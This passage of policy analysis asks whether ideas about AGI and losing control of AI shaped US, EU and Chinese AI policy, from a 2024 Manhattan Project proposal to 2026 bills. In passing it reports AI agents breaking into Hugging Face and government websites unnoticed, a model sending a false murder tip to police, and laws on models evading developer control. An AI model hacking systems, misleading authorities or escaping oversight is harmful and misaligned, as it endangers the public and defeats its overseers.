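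Of the studies discussed here, Bakiner's comes closest to measuring influence, because it examines papers that people sent, at a known date, to the officials writing the law. To show that this contact influenced the law, a researcher would still have to list what each group asked for, compare the list with the changes between the draft and the final Act, and check whether officials had already planned any of those changes.

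Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos on the four dimensions described earlier and found that all three writers treat AI's future as settled unless people adopt the writer's own remedy. They suggest that governments have absorbed this kind of certainty. In their abstract, they say they will examine how imaginaries "shape governance decisions", but they later acknowledge that it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries" and leave that question to future interviews. The study therefore shows what the manifestos contain and some ways that policy resembles them.

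Oldenburg and Papyshev compare thinking like that in a 2025 manifesto from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with an American order of 2023 and a European law of 2024. The manifesto also came too late to influence either measure, though the institute's earlier writing could have. They also find certainty about AI's future in Brazil, where the government treats AI as a condition of economic progress, and in Russia, where the government treats it as an asset that reduces dependence on Western companies. Neither strategy centres on AGI, so governments evidently don't need a picture of AGI to talk as if the future were fixed.

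Several recent measures and proposals do involve AGI or the loss of control closely enough to test.

| Measure | Status | Picture in the text | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission's call for an AGI programme, 2024 | Recommendation | One AGI race with one winner | Rivalry with China |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2024 | Law | Many models, treated as products | ChatGPT and lobbying |
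| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Several companies, each controlling its own models | Security incidents, and companies' wish to avoid laws |
| Three proposals in Congress, December 2026 | Not law | Several companies whose models might escape control | Security incidents and lobbying |
| Chinese statements, autumn 2026 | Essay and plans | A national tool that might escape control | Rivalry over who writes the world's rules |

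### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The programme would have funded leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long contracts, so the commission didn't specify a single machine or laboratory. But it treated AGI as something a country acquires, and it assumed that acquiring it first matters enormously. The recommendation shares the idea of a race with the single-AI picture, but the programme was meant to benefit the United States rather than humanity.

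The timing is consistent with influence, since Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project five months earlier and Altman had used the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, could plausibly have brought the idea in. He spoke publicly for the proposal while advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military and might gain from the project. Without the commission's drafts, outsiders can't tell whether the idea or the commercial interest mattered.

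Rivalry with China explains much of the recommendation, because the commission's job is to report on that rivalry. Governments have also paid for large AI programmes without any notion of AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars. The administration wanted new military capabilities and private-sector opportunities, and feared that Japan would dominate AI. This was more than a decade before anyone coined the term "AGI" in 1997. The programme failed to meet its own goals. Rivalry can therefore explain a big AI programme, but not the choice of AGI as its target.

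Congress didn't create the programme. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) called an effort on the scale of the "Manhattan Project". The order places the United States in a "decisive race", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. But its purpose, as the title of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) indicates, is to speed up scientific discovery. The government kept the race and the wartime comparison because of rivalry, but replaced the goal of AGI with AI as a tool for scientists.

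### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was close to the tool picture. It regulated AI by its use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Member states began discussing such rules late that year and agreed on a version in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore didn't prompt the discussions, but it is probably why general-purpose models dominated the negotiations in 2023.

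Under the final Act, every company that supplies a general-purpose model has to document it. Suppliers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, about half the number that outsiders estimate for GPT-4.

The Act's explanatory passages include ideas from AI safety research, such as problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. ChatGPT had done none of this in 2023, and no company had a commercial reason to ask for this wording. Some of the groups that brought these ideas to lawmakers can also be identified. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose models before ChatGPT existed.

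Economic interests explain the law's duties better than its list of risks. European companies that build products on American models had reason to want their suppliers to share the legal burden. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on the most general models, and France and Germany had promising AI start-ups of their own. The compromise that followed looks like ordinary bargaining. But bargaining and the excitement over ChatGPT alone would be unlikely to produce a law that mentions self-replication, so ideas about losing control of AI probably had some influence on the list of risks.

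The lawmakers behind the EU AI Act assumed many models and many suppliers overseen by a regulator, much as European law treats medicines or lifts, rather than a single AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that the Act relies on officials identifying risks in advance and on those risks not changing. That criticism is fair to the Act's fixed categories of use, but less fair to its rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission can change the computing threshold and add models that fall below it.

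### The White House accord

The American government's attitude to AI safety changed a great deal in little more than a year. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for companies to be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state laws, which, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, that was exceptionally good at hacking. By May the White House was considering a working group that could oversee tests of powerful models before release.

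The resulting order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to arrange "secure frontier model deployment". It asked companies for 30 days' access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Defense One therefore judged it kinder to business in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The think tank adds that the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models in August but didn't publish it.

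Events explain this change better than any picture of AGI. In *White House working group on AI*, a Future of Life Institute statement, Hardin (2026) called Mythos, a model that could break into computers, "a wakeup call". The institute had been warning about superintelligence for years, but this White House acted only after Mythos appeared, and then within weeks. Ideas may still have affected how officials classified the event. British officials had defined "frontier AI" for an international safety summit in 2023, so a category of models to regulate already existed by 2026.

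Several incidents followed. Görgen reports that, besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator without the company noticing. On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord's title uses "super intelligence" in Trump's broad sense.

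The signatories agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, to keep the models from hacking into systems, and to bring in outside evaluators. Trump called the commitments "morally binding," but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. The auditors' reports go to an independent committee, not to a public authority. According to Görgen, Zuckerberg explained that this committee is each company's board.

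The people who brought these ideas into the accord are easy to name, because they took part in the talks, but so are their interests. The companies got federal approval for regulating themselves while Trump went on opposing legislation. Görgen adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to set up their own standards body. The hacking clause was a direct response to the summer's incidents. The influence of ideas is needed to explain only the word "alignment", which a few research institutes had used for years before presidents and chief executives signed documents containing it.

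Trump's own remarks that day were closer to the tool picture. Duball quotes him as saying he believed that frontier models would "be used for the good", and that "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do this. Law enforcement suits the case of a criminal who uses a model to rob a bank, but in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, so there was no criminal user to arrest. His picture of AI may have made a voluntary pact seem adequate, though his dislike of regulation would have led him to favor one anyway.

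After Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced that notifying the government of such incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*. Trump had endorsed a voluntary system no more than three weeks before the announcement.

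### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

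None of the proposals favors one company or creates a joint project. The sponsors assume there will be several companies, any of which might lose control of a model. They want the government to do the checking that supporters of many AIs would leave partly to rival AIs. The security incidents explain most of this. After a summer of break-ins, a legislator with no opinion about AGI could easily support testing, blocking and liability.

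The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and the incidents don't explain this provision as well. Governments don't normally limit how quickly cars or medicines improve. The provision makes most sense to someone who expects recursive self-improvement. Altman and Brockman were also asking for limits around the end of November, so we would need to see the drafts to tell who influenced whom. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. By then, at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI could do tasks 32 times as long.

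Company lobbying is well documented. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released an earlier bipartisan draft at about the same time. In late September, Amodei brought John Thune, the Senate majority leader, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks, according to Görgen.

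OpenAI called part of its blueprint "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would copy recent and pending state laws. The influence of ideas on policy is easier to trace in one of those laws than in anything from Washington. In 2024 the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, co-sponsored a California bill on the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2025 he signed a milder bill that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law counts a model's "evading the control" of its developer among those risks. Anthropic's 2026 draft for Congress uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the California law.

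The California law satisfies the test better than the federal measures do. The warnings came first, the law's wording matches them, and the people who carried the idea into legislation are on record as sponsors. The law also came before the 2026 incidents, so those can't explain it. Lobbying is still part of the explanation, since Anthropic supported the 2025 bill and already published much of what it requires, but that doesn't explain why anybody wrote rules about AI evading control in the first place. The frightening picture of a powerful AI that nobody can stop influenced this law, and it led to disclosure rules for several companies, with no attempt to build a good AI first.

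### China's warnings

Chinese policy long fitted the tool picture. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a state that treats AI as indispensable for social stability and economic modernisation and directs it through central planning. The language became more alarming in November 2026, when *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

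The term "intelligence explosion" comes from Good, but it isn't known who brought it into *Qiushi*. The American security incidents of 2026 can't fully explain the warning there, because a Chinese standards committee had already published a safety framework in September 2024 that listed the danger of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from people. The incidents may have led the party's main journal to take up a warning that had previously appeared in a technical document.

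Rivalry is another possible explanation. The essay is about global governance, and in 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Warning of a danger that American companies have made visible is a good way to argue that other countries should help write the rules. A government can believe in a danger and also find it useful, and an essay can't show how much each motive matters.

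China's measures are better evidence than the essay. On 3 November its planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, ifeng, November 2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Officials who thought the next model might escape everyone's control would be unlikely to make it easier to publish. So far China's rules treat AI mainly as a valuable technology that foreigners might copy or misuse, and the fear of losing control still appears mostly in Chinese essays.

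### Does talk of AGI crowd out other policy?

The AI Now Institute thinks talk of AGI affects policy mainly by leading governments not to act. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim. In its view, the belief that AGI will soon arrive whatever anyone does gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing AI affects their citizens. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued along these lines that people won't organise themselves to solve climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and let AI solve it.

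AI Now also blames people who warn about AGI because, in its view, they make AI sound all-powerful, feed the arms race with China, and narrow the debate to whether AI should go faster or slower. It argues that this narrow debate gives technical experts more weight than nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who oppose facial recognition in schools. Salvaggio speculates that a leader with many connected problems and no quick solution might "crave the answer these companies are selling".

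The reply is that warnings about AGI have also produced regulation, some of which covers present harms. In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and worker displacement before national security, so its drafters evidently addressed both kinds of worry. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the Action Plan justified this by the need to lead the world and cut bureaucracy. Rivalry and a preference for free markets are therefore enough to explain that decision.

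AI Now's point about export controls also needs qualifying. American officials justified the first broad limits on selling advanced chips to China, in October 2022, mainly by citing military uses such as weapons design. The 2026 controls on Anthropic's models were a response to the models' hacking ability. Fear of AGI may have made such controls easier to defend, but officials had more ordinary reasons as well.

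Some lawmakers are still working on existing AI. According to Duball, American state legislatures are concentrating on chatbots and on software that makes automated decisions about people. Redress for people whom AI has already harmed is weaker. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research that only a few AI incidents lead to compensation, usually under older laws such as those on intellectual property. They blame the habit of regulating against predicted risks, a fault of most AI rules, not only those that mention AGI.

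Testing AI Now's claim would require a proposal about present harms that officials dropped because of what they expected from future AI. One American case comes close. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force published a long report on AI, with recommendations on privacy, civil rights, education, health care and other everyday matters. According to Duball, Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that those ideas had been "rendered obsolete". He gave the speed of technological progress as a reason, as AI Now would predict, but he also said that consensus had been elusive. The president also opposed federal legislation, so the recommendations might have failed even if AI had not advanced.
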